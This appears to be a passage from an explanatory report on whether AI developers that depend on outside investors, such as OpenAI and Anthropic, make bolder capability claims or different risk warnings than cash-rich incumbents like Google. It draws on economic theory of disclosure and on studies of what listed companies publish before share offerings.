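# How funding structure shapes the way AI developers talk about capabilities and risk

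## How do AI developers pay for their work?

The companies that build the largest AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, need enormous sums for chips, data centers and researchers, and they spend much of it years before the products earn it back. Some of them get the money by repeatedly selling shares to outside investors. Others take most of it from the profits of older businesses such as advertising, software or online retail.

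A fundraising developer is a company that can keep operating only by repeatedly selling shares to outside investors. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the standard example. A cash-generating incumbent is an established company that can pay for most of its AI work with profits from other products, as Google can. Do the two kinds of company talk about AI differently, and if so, is funding the reason?

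Do AI developers that are raising money make bolder capability claims, meaning public statements about what their AI can do now or will do later? Do they issue more or fewer danger warnings, meaning public statements that their own technology could cause serious harm? These questions may well have different answers, and nobody seems to have tested either directly. Anyone who wants an answer has to piece it together from economic theory, research on other industries, and what AI companies have said and when.

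### Shares, loans and profits

Equity issuance is the sale of new shares to raise money. The buyers become part owners, and the company never has to pay them back. The existing owners end up with a smaller share of the company, and how much smaller depends on the price. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that investors had committed $122 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $852 billion, which includes the new money. Once all of it arrives, the new investors will own about 14% of OpenAI (122 divided by 852). At half that valuation, the same $122 billion would have bought them about 29%.

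OpenAI raised this money in a private funding round, in which a company not listed on a stock exchange sells shares to selected investors. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). But $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. So a company may not yet have all the money investors have committed, and investors can make payment conditional on the technology itself.

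AI developers tend to raise money in successive rounds. OpenAI announced its $122 billion round a year after one of $40 billion, according to Neowin's *OpenAI becomes a $852 billion giant with record-breaking $122B funding round* (2026). Its rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, raised $30 billion in February 2026 and another $65 billion in May.

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the general public for the first time and the shares begin to trade on an exchange. Anthropic did this in November 2026, and sources give two figures for the size of the sale. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026) gives $81.3 billion, which excludes 147 million extra shares that the banks organizing the sale had an option to buy at the offering price of $83. The banks bought all of them, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, the figure Anthropic (2026) gave when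 the sale closed. About $91.6 billion of that went to the company, and the rest went to existing shareholders who were selling their own shares.

Debt is money a company must repay with interest. A lender gains nothing extra if the borrower becomes ten times as valuable, so it mostly cares whether the borrower can make the payments. Heavy borrowing therefore suits companies with a steady income. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has even sold a 100-year bond, according to Axios' *Alphabet seeks $80 billion to fund AI buildout*. OpenAI has a bank credit line of about $4.7 billion, which is small next to its share sales, and had not drawn on it when the March round closed.

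The remaining source is profits, or more exactly operating cash flow, which is the cash a company's ordinary business brings in after running costs but before capital expenditure. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived things like data centers. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. As long as it stays above zero, a company can in principle pay for everything it is building without raising outside money.

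### What investors get to know

Investors who buy shares in a company face information asymmetry, meaning that its managers know more than they do about what it is worth. In AI the gap can be wide, because the managers have seen the unreleased model, the failed training runs and the computing bills.

Companies close some of the gap through voluntary disclosure, which is information they publish although no law requires it. This includes test results in blog posts, interviews with chief executives, and much safety research. In announcing its March funding round, for example, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, $2 billion in monthly revenue, and revenue growing four times faster than Alphabet's and Meta's did in their day. These figures may all be accurate, but OpenAI chose which ones to include.

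US law requires a company selling shares to the public to publish a prospectus, the legal document that describes the company to buyers. In a first listing, the prospectus is part of a filing called Form S-1. The prospectus has a risk factors section, which lists what could go wrong, as do annual reports. Anthropic's risk factors include catastrophic harm from AI itself. US law also limits what a company may say during a quiet period around a public offering.

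A company can send a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, before any of this becomes public. When Anthropic did so, it announced little more than the submission itself. It said that it had not yet set the price or the number of shares, and that the notice was not an offer to sell anything.

Private share sales are subject to lighter rules than public offerings. When Anthropic listed, it also sold $26.0 billion of shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, at $83 a share, the same price as in the public offering. It did not register that sale under the Securities Act, which governs public offerings. These private buyers could still read the public prospectus. An ordinary private round has no public prospectus, so outsiders depend on leaks and whatever the company decides to publish.

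### Where the main developers stand

The position in early December 2026 is roughly this:

| Developer | Main source of money | Recent large raise | Listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private rounds, plus revenue | $122 billion committed, March 2026; a further round in progress in November | No; filed confidentially in June 2026, then postponed |
| Anthropic | Private rounds until November 2026, plus revenue | $91.6 billion from its first listing and $26.0 billion privately, November 2026 | Yes, since November 2026 |
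| xAI (within SpaceX) | SpaceX's share sales and its satellite business | $75 billion, June 2026 | Yes, through SpaceX, since June 2026 |
| Google (Alphabet) | Profits, mainly from advertising | Share sales of about $85 billion, announced June 2026 | Yes |
| Meta | Profits from advertising | $30 billion of bonds, October 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Profits from software and cloud computing | None comparable in 2025 | Yes |
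| Amazon | Profits from cloud computing and retail | $15 billion of bonds, November 2025 | Yes |
| Mistral | Private rounds | €1.7 billion, September 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek | Its founder's fortune until June 2026, private rounds since | $15 billion, October 2026 | No; may list in Shanghai |

The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral date from 2025, and any of those four may have raised more since.

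xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, no longer exists as a separate business. It merged in February 2026 with SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In June SpaceX sold about 556 million shares at $135 each, and AI computing was one of the declared uses of the money, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026).

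xAI is now part of SpaceX, which is not really a cash-generating incumbent. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, and its satellite internet service, Starlink, was its only profitable unit, according to prospectus figures in Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). The AI unit, which also includes the social network X, brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, which is more than the AI unit brought in that whole quarter.

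DeepSeek, a Chinese developer founded in 2023, fitted neither description for most of its life. It had relied entirely on the personal wealth of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to The Information (2026). The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* traces the money to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang also founded. In June 2026 DeepSeek closed a round of 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, including 20 billion yuan from Liang. By late October it had completed another round of $15 billion, nearly double its initial target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). DeepSeek wanted the additional money for expansion, including more computing capacity. Its managers nonetheless told potential investors that they would put groundbreaking research ahead of short-term commercialization, Fortune (2026)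 reported.

### The two groups overlap

In the summer of 2025, it was still fairly easy to distinguish developers that had their own money to spend on AI, such as Meta, from those that had to raise it, such as OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's AI infrastructure spending of $72 billion was almost 80% larger than OpenAI's entire fundraising round for the year.

Alphabet then began asking investors for money too. Its operating cash flow over the twelve months to spring 2026 was $174 billion, according to Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026), and it held $127 billion in cash and securities. Even so, it announced a plan at the start of June to sell $80 billion of new shares: $30 billion through underwriters, $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, and $40 billion gradually on the open market from the third quarter. Investors wanted more than the $30 billion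 of underwritten shares on offer, and Alphabet sold them about $35 billion, raising the expected total to about $85 billion. Nearly half of that total was still only planned in June, though people often quote all of it as the sum Alphabet raised that month.

Alphabet's capital expenditure was about $31 billion in 2022. For 2026 it planned to spend $180 billion to $190 billion, and in July it raised that to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to S&P Global (2026), which also reported that free cash flow had fallen 74.1% from a year earlier. Alphabet has one of the largest cash flows in the world, yet it was on course to spend more cash on equipment in a year than its business had generated over the previous twelve months.

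Meanwhile, the developers that relied on fundraising were preparing to go public. When Anthropic filed its confidential draft, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* counted three American companies that might list in 2026 at more than $1 trillion each. No company had ever listed at that value on a US exchange. SpaceX and Anthropic went ahead. OpenAI filed in June, but *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) describes a September interview in which chief executive Sam Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety among other reasons.

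Ownership further blurs the distinction between incumbents and developers that raise money from investors. Amazon is a large investor in OpenAI, Google bought shares in Anthropic's private sale, and Microsoft has invested in both companies. An incumbent that owns part of a fundraising developer gains when investors think highly of that developer, whether or not the incumbent needs to raise money itself.

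### What if investors said no?

Sorting companies by whether they have ever sold shares, or by whether they trade on an exchange, would put Alphabet and Anthropic in the same group. A more useful test is how badly a company would fare if investors declined to buy the next shares it offered.

If nobody had bought Alphabet's shares in June, the company would have faced a gap of very roughly $21 billion to $31 billion between its 2026 capital spending plan and its latest twelve months of operating cash flow. Its cash and securities would cover a gap of that size for four to six years. This crude estimate leaves out dividends, debt repayments and growth in cash flow, and Alphabet expects to spend significantly more on equipment in 2027. But Alphabet could also borrow or build fewer data centers, and Google Search would keep operating in the meantime.

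OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until 2030, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Raises $122B in Funding Round, Valuation Hits $852B*, and has talked of spending more than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure in the coming years. At the March rate of $2 billion a month, that is 58 years of revenue. Revenue is growing fast, so the 58 years is not a forecast, but OpenAI could not carry out most of the plan without investors.

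In autumn 2026, OpenAI sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Sources in Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026) called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a later listing. By early November OpenAI had closed on $11 billion at a reduced valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). A few days later the total had reached $15 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). To raise $30 billion at the lower valuation, the existing owners would give up about 2.4% of the company instead of 2%. That difference is small, but the cut shows that investors' valuation of OpenAI can change by $250 billion within one round.

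On this test SpaceX falls in between, since Starlink's profits could keep part of the company going while the AI unit shrank. Anthropic's position changed in November 2026, when it raised nearly $118 billion before fees and came to need investors' goodwill less urgently. Its managers still have reason to care about the share price, because its 5,300 employees hold stock worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR. Managers at Google and Meta have a similar concern, however much cash those companies have.

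Developers therefore depend on investors to different degrees, and a single company's dependence can change over time. This means they don't divide cleanly into two groups, but it also makes it possible to compare a company with its earlier self. DeepSeek has the same founder and does the same kind of work as it did before June 2026. If its public statements changed once it began to court investors, that would be better evidence of the effect of funding than any contrast between OpenAI and Google, which differ in many other ways.

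## Why would needing outside money change what a company says?

In 1984 the economists Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf published a model of a company that has a profitable project but no cash to pay for it. Its managers know what the company is worth, investors do not, and the managers act for the existing owners. Some companies in this position turn the project down because the existing owners would lose more from the sale of underpriced shares than they would gain from the project.

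Suppose a company is worth either 100 or 200, with equal chance, and only its managers know which. It needs 50 for a project that will add 10. After it raises the money and completes the project, the company will be worth 160 or 260, an average of 210. Because investors can't tell which, they will ask for 50/210 of the shares, about 24%, in return for their 50.

If the company is the better one, selling shares would leave its existing owners with 76% of 260, or 198. They have 200 if they do nothing, so they do not sell, and nobody gets the 10. Owners of the weaker company would gladly sell on those terms, but once investors realize that only weaker companies are selling, they will ask for 50/160 of the shares, about 31%.

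| What happens | Better company's owners end up with | Weaker company's owners end up with |
|---|---|---|
| The company does nothing | 200 | 100 |
| It sells shares at the average price | 198 | 122 |
| It sells, and investors know the truth | 210 | 110 |
| It sells, and investors mistake it for the other company | 179 | 129 |

If the better company could prove its quality, its owners would end up with 210, so they would pay something to provide that proof. The weaker company's owners end up with 129 instead of 110 if investors mistake it for the better one, and the new investors lose the extra 19. A company that already has 50 in cash can pay for the project itself, so its owners get the full 10 whatever anyone else believes.

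A company that needs outside money has reason to offer honest evidence of its strengths, but also to exaggerate them. Finance researchers call it "hyping" when a company uses disclosure to raise its share price above what the facts support before it sells shares. When an AI developer announces a remarkable new model just before a funding round, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the model is that good or the developer is exaggerating to raise money.

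### How much is there to gain?

AI developers do sell shares, and the example allows for that. The better company would sell even at the average price if the project added more than about 12. But even a very profitable project leaves both companies with a reason to influence what investors believe. If the project adds 100, the better company's owners end up with 292 at the average price and 300 if investors know the truth, while the weaker company's owners get 214 if investors overrate it and 200 if they don't.

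Beyer and Guttman (2010), in *Voluntary disclosure, disclosure bias and real effects*, extended the 1984 model to companies that can publish reports. They give a formula for how much a company's owners gain when investors overrate it. If the company raises an amount *I* for a project with expected profit *r*, and investors value its existing business at *y* when it is really worth *x*, the owners gain *I*(*y* − *x*)/(*y* + *I* + *r*). With the numbers above, that is 50 × 100/260, or about 19.

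For small exaggerations, each extra dollar of perceived value is worth, to the existing owners, the fraction of the company they are selling. When OpenAI agreed to sell about 14% of itself in March 2026, an extra dollar was worth about 14 cents to them. In the autumn round it would have been worth about 2.4 cents, even if OpenAI had raised all it was seeking. A company's motive to exaggerate can therefore shrink to a sixth within a year. But these figures cover only the gains from a single round, and a company that expects to sell shares again also has later rounds to consider. Alphabet had the same kind of motive when it sold shares in June 2026.

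The gain from selling shares at an inflated price also depends on who buys them. If the existing owners bought all the new shares in proportion to their holdings, they would only be overcharging themselves. Consistent with this, a study of 4,708 share offerings by Heron and Lie (2004), *A Comparison of the Motivations for and the Information Content*, found signs that companies had inflated their earnings around ordinary sales of new shares, but not around offerings to existing shareholders.

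### Why silence looks bad

A claim helps a company raise money only if investors believe it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a hypothetical share offering at which the company's officers present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of new technology. An accountant has checked the statement. Nobody can check the forecast until the year is over, and the demonstration proves that the technology worked at least once.

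When buyers can check a seller's claims, they assume the worst of a seller who says nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are inside, and the law forbids lying. If the label gives no number, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the label says "at least six", the buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Sellers expect buyers to reason this way, so they disclose the true number. This holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

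*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot falsify them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman hides is very unfavorable, so the salesman hides nothing. This result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

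AI developers often fail to meet the second condition. A company that publishes its model's scores on six tests may have run sixty, and investors have no list of the others, so they may not know whether it ran a particular test. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2021), in *Disclosing to informed traders*, describe the same problem in drug development, where a company can keep quiet about a failed trial. They cite an analysis of 400 randomly chosen clinical trials, 30% of which had no disclosed results four years after finishing. In their model, investors with some information of their own may overvalue a silent company when they think its managers might have nothing to report.

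Disclosure also has a cost because it informs rivals. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) revisits Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which disclosure is costly and managers want the highest possible market value. They publish good news and can withhold bad news even though investors know that silence tends to mean bad news.

Suppose a company may be worth anything from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely, and publishing proof of its value costs it 10 because competitors learn from it. A company worth 120 is left with 110 if it publishes. If every company worth less than 120 stays quiet, the silent ones are worth 110 on average, and investors will pay 110 for them. A company worth exactly 120 therefore does equally well either way, and only companies worth more than that gain by publishing. If the cost rises to 20, the threshold rises to 140. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson,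 2001) gives the general rule that a higher cost raises the threshold for disclosure, and adds that more precise information lowers it, because withholding precise information does a company more harm.

The details that would best persuade someone to invest in an AI company, such as how it trained its model and how much that cost, are also the ones a competitor would most like to have. A developer with excellent results may therefore withhold the evidence and simply assert that the results are excellent.

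### When talk costs nothing

Grossman also gives an example of this kind of fallback. A doctor would need years to explain to a patient what he has contributed to the study of ulcers. He can say in a second that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient can't verify that, partly because it isn't clear what "best" means. A claim to have "the world's most capable AI model" has the same problem.

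*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) examines when a listener should believe someone who faces no direct penalty for lying. In its main example, Sally is applying for a job and knows her own ability, but the employer doesn't. If she would be miserable in a job that didn't suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can simply ask. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. A developer looking for money is like Sally in the second case, because it would like investors to think highly of its technology whether or not the technology is good.

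Sally could do something demanding instead, such as taking a hard course that a less able person wouldn't bother with. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that is believable because it wouldn't be worth doing for someone who didn't mean it.

Farrell and Rabin take an intermediate case from the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. Sally would like to seem somewhat better than she is, but not so much better that she ends up in a job she can't handle. Suppose ability runs from 0 to 100, every value is equally likely, and she would like the employer to think she is 10 points better than she is. The employer can't believe any exact number she gives, because she would always inflate it. But she can credibly say "low" if her ability is below 30 and "high" if it is above. The employer then assumes 15 or 65. At 30 she would like to pass for 40, and both answers miss that by 25,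 so she doesn't mind which she gives, while below 30 she prefers "low".

Developers have some reason for similar restraint, because those that must face the same investors next year, or deliver what they promised customers, don't want to create expectations they can't meet. If this restraint is strong enough, vague claims ("this is a big step up from our last model") may be informative even though precise forecasts are not. If it is weak, neither kind of claim is informative.

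This reasoning assumes that speakers will lie whenever it helps them and that listeners are suspicious. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests, and also to question each other's statements less. Honest managers hype less, but trusting investors make hype more profitable.

### Exaggeration that fools nobody

Most of what companies say is unaudited, but a manager who stretches the truth still risks something, perhaps a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. Beyer and Guttman study this case. In their model, a manager may publish a report on the company's value and may inflate it, but faces a penalty that rises at an increasing rate as the report departs from the truth.

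In one model of company reporting, every manager who reports anything inflates it, except one whose company is worth nothing, and investors fully correct for the inflation. Managers still inflate because investors expect them to. Suppose investors assume that every company adds 20 to its true value, so they subtract 20 from whatever they read. An honest company worth 200 would then look as if it were worth 180. Managers therefore exaggerate to avoid being undervalued, and nobody gains. If AI fundraising works like this, bold claims may be common without deceiving investors, and finding that a company exaggerated would not show that anyone overpaid for its shares.

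In the model, a manager stays silent and gives up the project when the inflation investors expect would cost more than the project is worth. This happens at companies of middling value, where inflation is greatest. The weakest company has no weaker one to distinguish itself from, and a very valuable company gives up such a small fraction of its shares to raise the money that it has little to gain from inflating its report. In the numerical example, every company reports and invests if the project returns 25% on the money raised, but the middling ones drop out if it returns 12%.

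In the model, every company needs the same amount of money, but in AI the leaders raise far more than anyone else. So we can't conclude from it that second-tier AI developers will exaggerate most and the leader least.

In the model, managers also exaggerate less when the project is more profitable, because differences in the value of the existing business then matter less. This result is harder to apply to AI, so the enormous profits investors expect don't necessarily mean that developers will be fairly sober in their claims. Beyer and Guttman assume, to keep the mathematics manageable, that everyone agrees on the project's expected profit and only the value of the existing business is in doubt. With AI developers, the doubt is mostly about the project. Investors can look at OpenAI's revenue, but they can't see how good the next AI model will be or whether it will justify the data centers,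 which is what capability claims are about.

Supervision seems to curb managers' optimism. Beyer and Guttman cite research by Ajinkya, Bhojraj and Sengupta, who found that managers make less optimistic earnings forecasts when more of the directors come from outside the company and institutions own more of the shares.

Investors can also protect themselves through the terms of the deal. Grossman shows that when buyers can't check a product's quality but can see whether it breaks down, a warranty can serve as evidence of quality, because buyers suspect that a seller who offers less than full cover is hiding something. The conditions Amazon attached to most of its investment in OpenAI work somewhat like a warranty, since they reduce Amazon's need to rely on what others say about the technology's progress.

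### Why incumbents talk too

In Beyer and Guttman's model, a company that isn't raising money gains nothing from disclosure, because its owner waits for the profits and isn't affected by what outsiders think. If real companies were like this, Google and Meta would have had little reason to boast about AI while they paid for it from advertising revenue.

Real companies have hired managers, though, and many are paid partly in shares. An executive who plans to sell $100 million of stock soon makes $1 million from a 1% rise in the price, whether or not the company is selling any. This incentive is enough in Verrecchia's model, where managers want a high market value now and pick out the good news even though they have no project to finance. Share-based pay can also give managers a reason to publish bad news. Beyer and Guttman mention a model in which managers do so because they want a low share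 price, as an executive might just before receiving options with an exercise price set at the market price.

Hiring gives incumbents another reason to talk. The best AI researchers can choose where they work, and many want to work where the most advanced systems are. Part of their pay usually comes in shares, so a candidate deciding between Google and Anthropic needs much the same persuading as an investor. Managers also have their own careers to consider. Verrecchia notes that they may hold back information because outsiders would use it to judge them as well as the company.

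Regulators also hear what companies tell investors, so a company that already dominates search or social networking may not want to say that its AI is years ahead of everyone else's. A smaller developer has less reason to worry about competition authorities. Banerjee and colleagues list other drawbacks of disclosure that accounting standard-setters recognize: it can weaken a company's position in bargaining with customers, suppliers and employees, and it can lead to lawsuits. An incumbent has more customers, suppliers and employees to bargain with, and more money that someone could sue for.

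An existing business probably has its greatest effect on what a company says about danger. If Microsoft announced that AI might kill a great many people, it would be talking about something it is adding to office software that companies pay for every month. Meta would be saying it to its advertisers. A startup whose only product is AI has no older business to frighten customers away from, but it does have AI customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell to large companies that also dislike alarm.

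### What to look for

If needing money affects what companies say, developers that are raising funds should make more and bolder capability claims than incumbents that generate their own cash. They should make most of these claims in the months before a private round, especially one in which they are selling a large share of the company. Before a public offering, however, the quiet period discourages such claims. DeepSeek should have started saying more about its abilities as it began to seek outside investors in 2026.

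The difference between the two kinds of company may be modest, since share-based pay and hiring give the incumbents reasons to boast as well. It could also arise even if funding has no effect on what companies say. People who believe that AI is about to transform the world will want to build more than they can pay for, so they will seek investors, and they will make bold claims because they believe them. Even a clear difference would not show whether the extra claims were accurate or exaggerated. Someone would have to check later which of them came true.

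The theory doesn't clearly predict how needing outside money affects danger warnings, because a warning could raise or lower investors' estimate of the company. "Our model could help someone make a biological weapon" implies that the model is very capable, which is good news for a shareholder, but also that lawsuits and regulation may be coming, which is bad news. Some theorists have described companies that publish bad news to deter rivals or regulators, which would give a developer a reason to warn even if investors disliked it.

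The incumbents' older businesses make the comparison harder still. Google and Microsoft may say less about catastrophe than OpenAI and Anthropic because they have more customers to upset, so fundraising developers could look outspoken for reasons unrelated to their funding. The timing of warnings could help separate these explanations. If warnings attract or deter investment, a developer should change how often it gives them as a funding round approaches. If the difference comes from having an older business to protect, an approaching round should have no effect.

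## What do listed companies say before they sell new shares?

Finance researchers have studied what companies publish before selling shares, mostly in seasoned equity offerings, where a company already listed on a stock exchange sells more shares, as Alphabet did in June 2026. Listed shares are priced every day, so if a company talks up its price before a sale, researchers can look for the fall that should follow once investors realize the shares are overpriced.

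Lang and Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, compared companies that sold shares with similar companies that didn't. Starting six months before the offering, the companies selling shares sharply increased their disclosure. The increase was greatest in the kinds of disclosure managers had the most discretion over. It also tended to be larger when existing shareholders, who gain directly from a high price, were selling some of their own shares in the same offering. The companies' earnings at the time and afterward did not explain the increase.

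*Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* (Shroff, Sun and colleagues, 2013) notes that the sample was 41 small industrial companies in 1992, and that their press releases also became more optimistic. But the companies didn't make forward-looking statements, such as profit forecasts, more often than before.

### What the share prices suggest

A company's share price usually drops by 2% to 3% when it announces an offering, because investors suspect that managers prefer to sell shares when the price is too high. Lang and Lundholm found that the drop was much larger for companies that had increased their disclosure beforehand. These companies' share prices rose before the announcement, then fell when it was made and kept falling afterwards. Share prices also rose beforehand at companies with steady disclosure, but they fell only slightly at the announcement and showed no unusual movement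 after it.

Suppose a company's shares are worth $100, and the company releases a run of good news that lifts them to $110. When it then announces an offering, investors suspect the news was meant to raise the price, and the shares fall to $104. Over the following months they return to $100. Investors had discounted only part of the hype, so anyone who bought at $104 paid $4 too much, and the company raised money more cheaply than it should have. Lang and Lundholm cautiously suggest that something like this happened.

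Publicity and a share sale would tend to come together even if nobody exaggerated, because a company with a promising new product has more to announce and also needs money to make the product. This doesn't explain why the shares did badly later, but market timing could. Managers may notice that investors have become too enthusiastic without the company's prompting, and sell shares while the enthusiasm lasts. Hemmings, Brennan and Merkl-Davies, in *Explaining Communication Choices during Equity Offerings*, doubt that this is the main reason for overpriced offerings, because most companies that sell shares have a pressing need for money and can't wait for a good moment. They think it more likely that managers decide to sell first and then try to raise the price.

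Honest companies may also choose to sell shares soon after publishing news, when investors know most about them. *The Effect of Information Releases on the Pricing and Timing of Equity* (1988) formally models this timing. But well-informed investors should be less alarmed by the announcement of a sale. This prediction fits companies with steady disclosure better than those that increased it.

The sample was also so small that a few unlucky companies could have shaped the result. Hemmings and colleagues point out that share prices also rose at the companies with steady disclosure. These companies may have been hyping too, by making their announcements more cheerful without issuing more of them.

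### The quiet period

The companies of 1992 may have avoided extra forecasts for legal reasons. The Securities Act of 1933 forbids a company to offer shares to the public before it files a registration statement, the document that contains the prospectus. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to include anything that might arouse public interest in the company. Lawyers call a violation "gun-jumping". The quiet period is the time when a company risks gun-jumping. The law never defined exactly when this period began, but most people took it to run from when a company first considered an offering until the sale was complete.

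The SEC can treat a company's remarks as gun-jumping, or promoting an offering too early, whatever the company intended. In May 2004 the chief executive of Salesforce, a software company that was about to list, told a reporter that the SEC prohibited him from saying anything that would hype the offering. He then discussed the software business and his competitors, and *The New York Times* published his remarks. According to Shroff and colleagues, the SEC treated this as gun-jumping. In such cases it can delay the offering, and buyers may get the right to return their shares for up to a year.

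*Information Management and the Gun-Jumping Rules* (Robertson, 2020) explains that the restrictions loosen once the company has filed its registration. Managers can then speak to investors in person at "road shows", but the prospectus is still almost the only written material they may use. Most of the limits end when the registration takes effect.

In 2005 the SEC relaxed the rules for the period before filing:

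| Type of company | More than 30 days before filing | Last 30 days before filing |
|---|---|---|
| Listing for the first time | Anything that doesn't mention the offering | The factual business information it normally releases, but no forecasts |
| Already reporting to the SEC | Anything that doesn't mention the offering | Facts and forecasts of the kind it normally releases |
| Large and well known | Anything, including an offer | Anything, including an offer |

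A company counts as large and well known if outsiders hold at least $700 million of its shares, or if it has recently issued $1 billion of registered debt. Alphabet easily qualifies. OpenAI and Anthropic were in the first row when they filed their drafts in 2026, so predicting what next year's models would be like would have been riskier for them than describing the current ones. Laws against fraud apply to every company at every stage.

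A company can still lose the 30-day rule's protection by accident, for example if a manager gives an interview five weeks before filing and the newspaper prints it two weeks later. The law firm Latham & Watkins said in 2005 that, because of cases like this, it would keep advising smaller companies to be cautious.

### What happened when the rules changed

Shroff and colleagues used the reform as a natural experiment. They examined 792 offerings from 2003 to 2008 by companies that were already listed, 454 before the reform and 338 after. They paired each company with one in the same industry that seemed about equally likely to sell shares but didn't. They counted forecasts and other press releases in the 90 days before each filing and compared these with releases in the year on either side.

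The reform seems mainly to have stopped companies from holding back before an offering. They had published unusually little in that period, but after the reform they published about as much as at other times. Forecasts rose by 36% and other press releases by 17%, both from a low base. Over 90 days, that is about one extra forecast for every eight offerings and two extra press releases for every three offerings.

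The balance also shifted towards good news. The researchers counted an announcement as good news if the company's shares beat the market in the three days around it, rather than judging its wording. To test whether the extra good news was hype, they checked whether companies that had published more good news had lower share returns in the 18 months after the offering, as they should if the news had inflated the price. They found no statistically significant link. But share returns vary so much that the test could easily have missed some hype, and three of the four estimates pointed weakly towards it.

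Meanwhile, information asymmetry fell. Dealers charge more to trade shares when they fear that the other side knows something they don't, and this part of the trading cost fell by about 17%. Analysts' earnings forecasts became about 15% more accurate. Share prices had usually dropped by about 2.1% when a company announced an offering, and that drop shrank by 0.7 percentage points. For a company increasing its shares by a fifth, a 2.1% drop costs existing owners about a tenth of the money raised, so the reform would have saved them about a third of that loss.

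The timing suggests that disclosure reduced information asymmetry. Large companies, which were no longer restricted in what they could say, published more in the last 30 days before filing. Smaller companies published more only before those 30 days began. In each group, information asymmetry fell during the same period that disclosure rose.

Lang and Lundholm saw signs of hyping in 1992, but this study found none a decade later. Shroff and colleagues think the reason may be the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a series of accounting scandals and which tightened financial reporting by listed companies. In a separate working paper, the same researchers found hyping before the Act but not after it. Better compulsory reporting may discourage exaggeration because investors can check companies' claims against it.

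### Press coverage

Robertson doubts that the reform was so harmless. She studied 1,408 offerings from the same years and measured how widely the press picked up each company's announcements. Her measure is (1 + news stories)/(1 + press releases), using daily averages over the 50 days before the sale. A company that issued a press release every five days and appeared in one story a day would score 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

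After the reform, the link between wide news coverage before an offering and later share performance became more negative for large companies, relative to smaller ones. When Robertson looked at press releases alone, she too found no such link. She suggests that investors know to discount what a company says about itself, but find it harder to discount a news story based on the same announcement.

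Her evidence has limits. The effect didn't appear when companies had registered shares in advance so they could sell whenever they chose. Part of the contrast came from the smaller companies, for which wide coverage became a better sign than before. She also can't rule out that managers picked moments when the news was already favorable. Still, her results are a reason not to rely on press releases alone. AI developers' claims often reach the public through interviews and news stories, so a count of official announcements would miss many of them.

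In May 2026, the SEC proposed another loosening of the rules. *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* (Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg, 2026) describes it as potentially the most significant in more than 20 years. The SEC estimates that the number of companies with the full set of freedoms could more than triple, according to Husch Blackwell's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Public Company Securities Offerings and Reporting Requirements*. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has also said he would welcome changes to the gun-jumping rules for companies going public (Insurance Journal, *SEC Chairman Eyes 'Gun-Jumping' Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs*, 2026). If the SEC makes these changes, researchers could repeat the before-and-after comparison with AI companies in the sample.

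### Flattering accounts

Companies can also make themselves look better through their accounts. Reported profit depends partly on judgments, such as when to count a sale or how much to set aside for customers who won't pay. The difference between reported profit and the cash that came in is called accruals. Researchers estimate the normal accruals for a given kind of company and treat any excess as a sign of earnings management, meaning that managers used their discretion to improve the figures.

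In 1998, Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and T. J. Wong found unusually high accruals before share offerings. The more a company seemed to have managed its earnings, the worse its business and shares did later. In *Disclosure frequency and earnings management*, Jo and Kim (2007) combined this research with the work on disclosure, examining 1,431 offerings from 1990 to 1997 and about 103,000 press releases.

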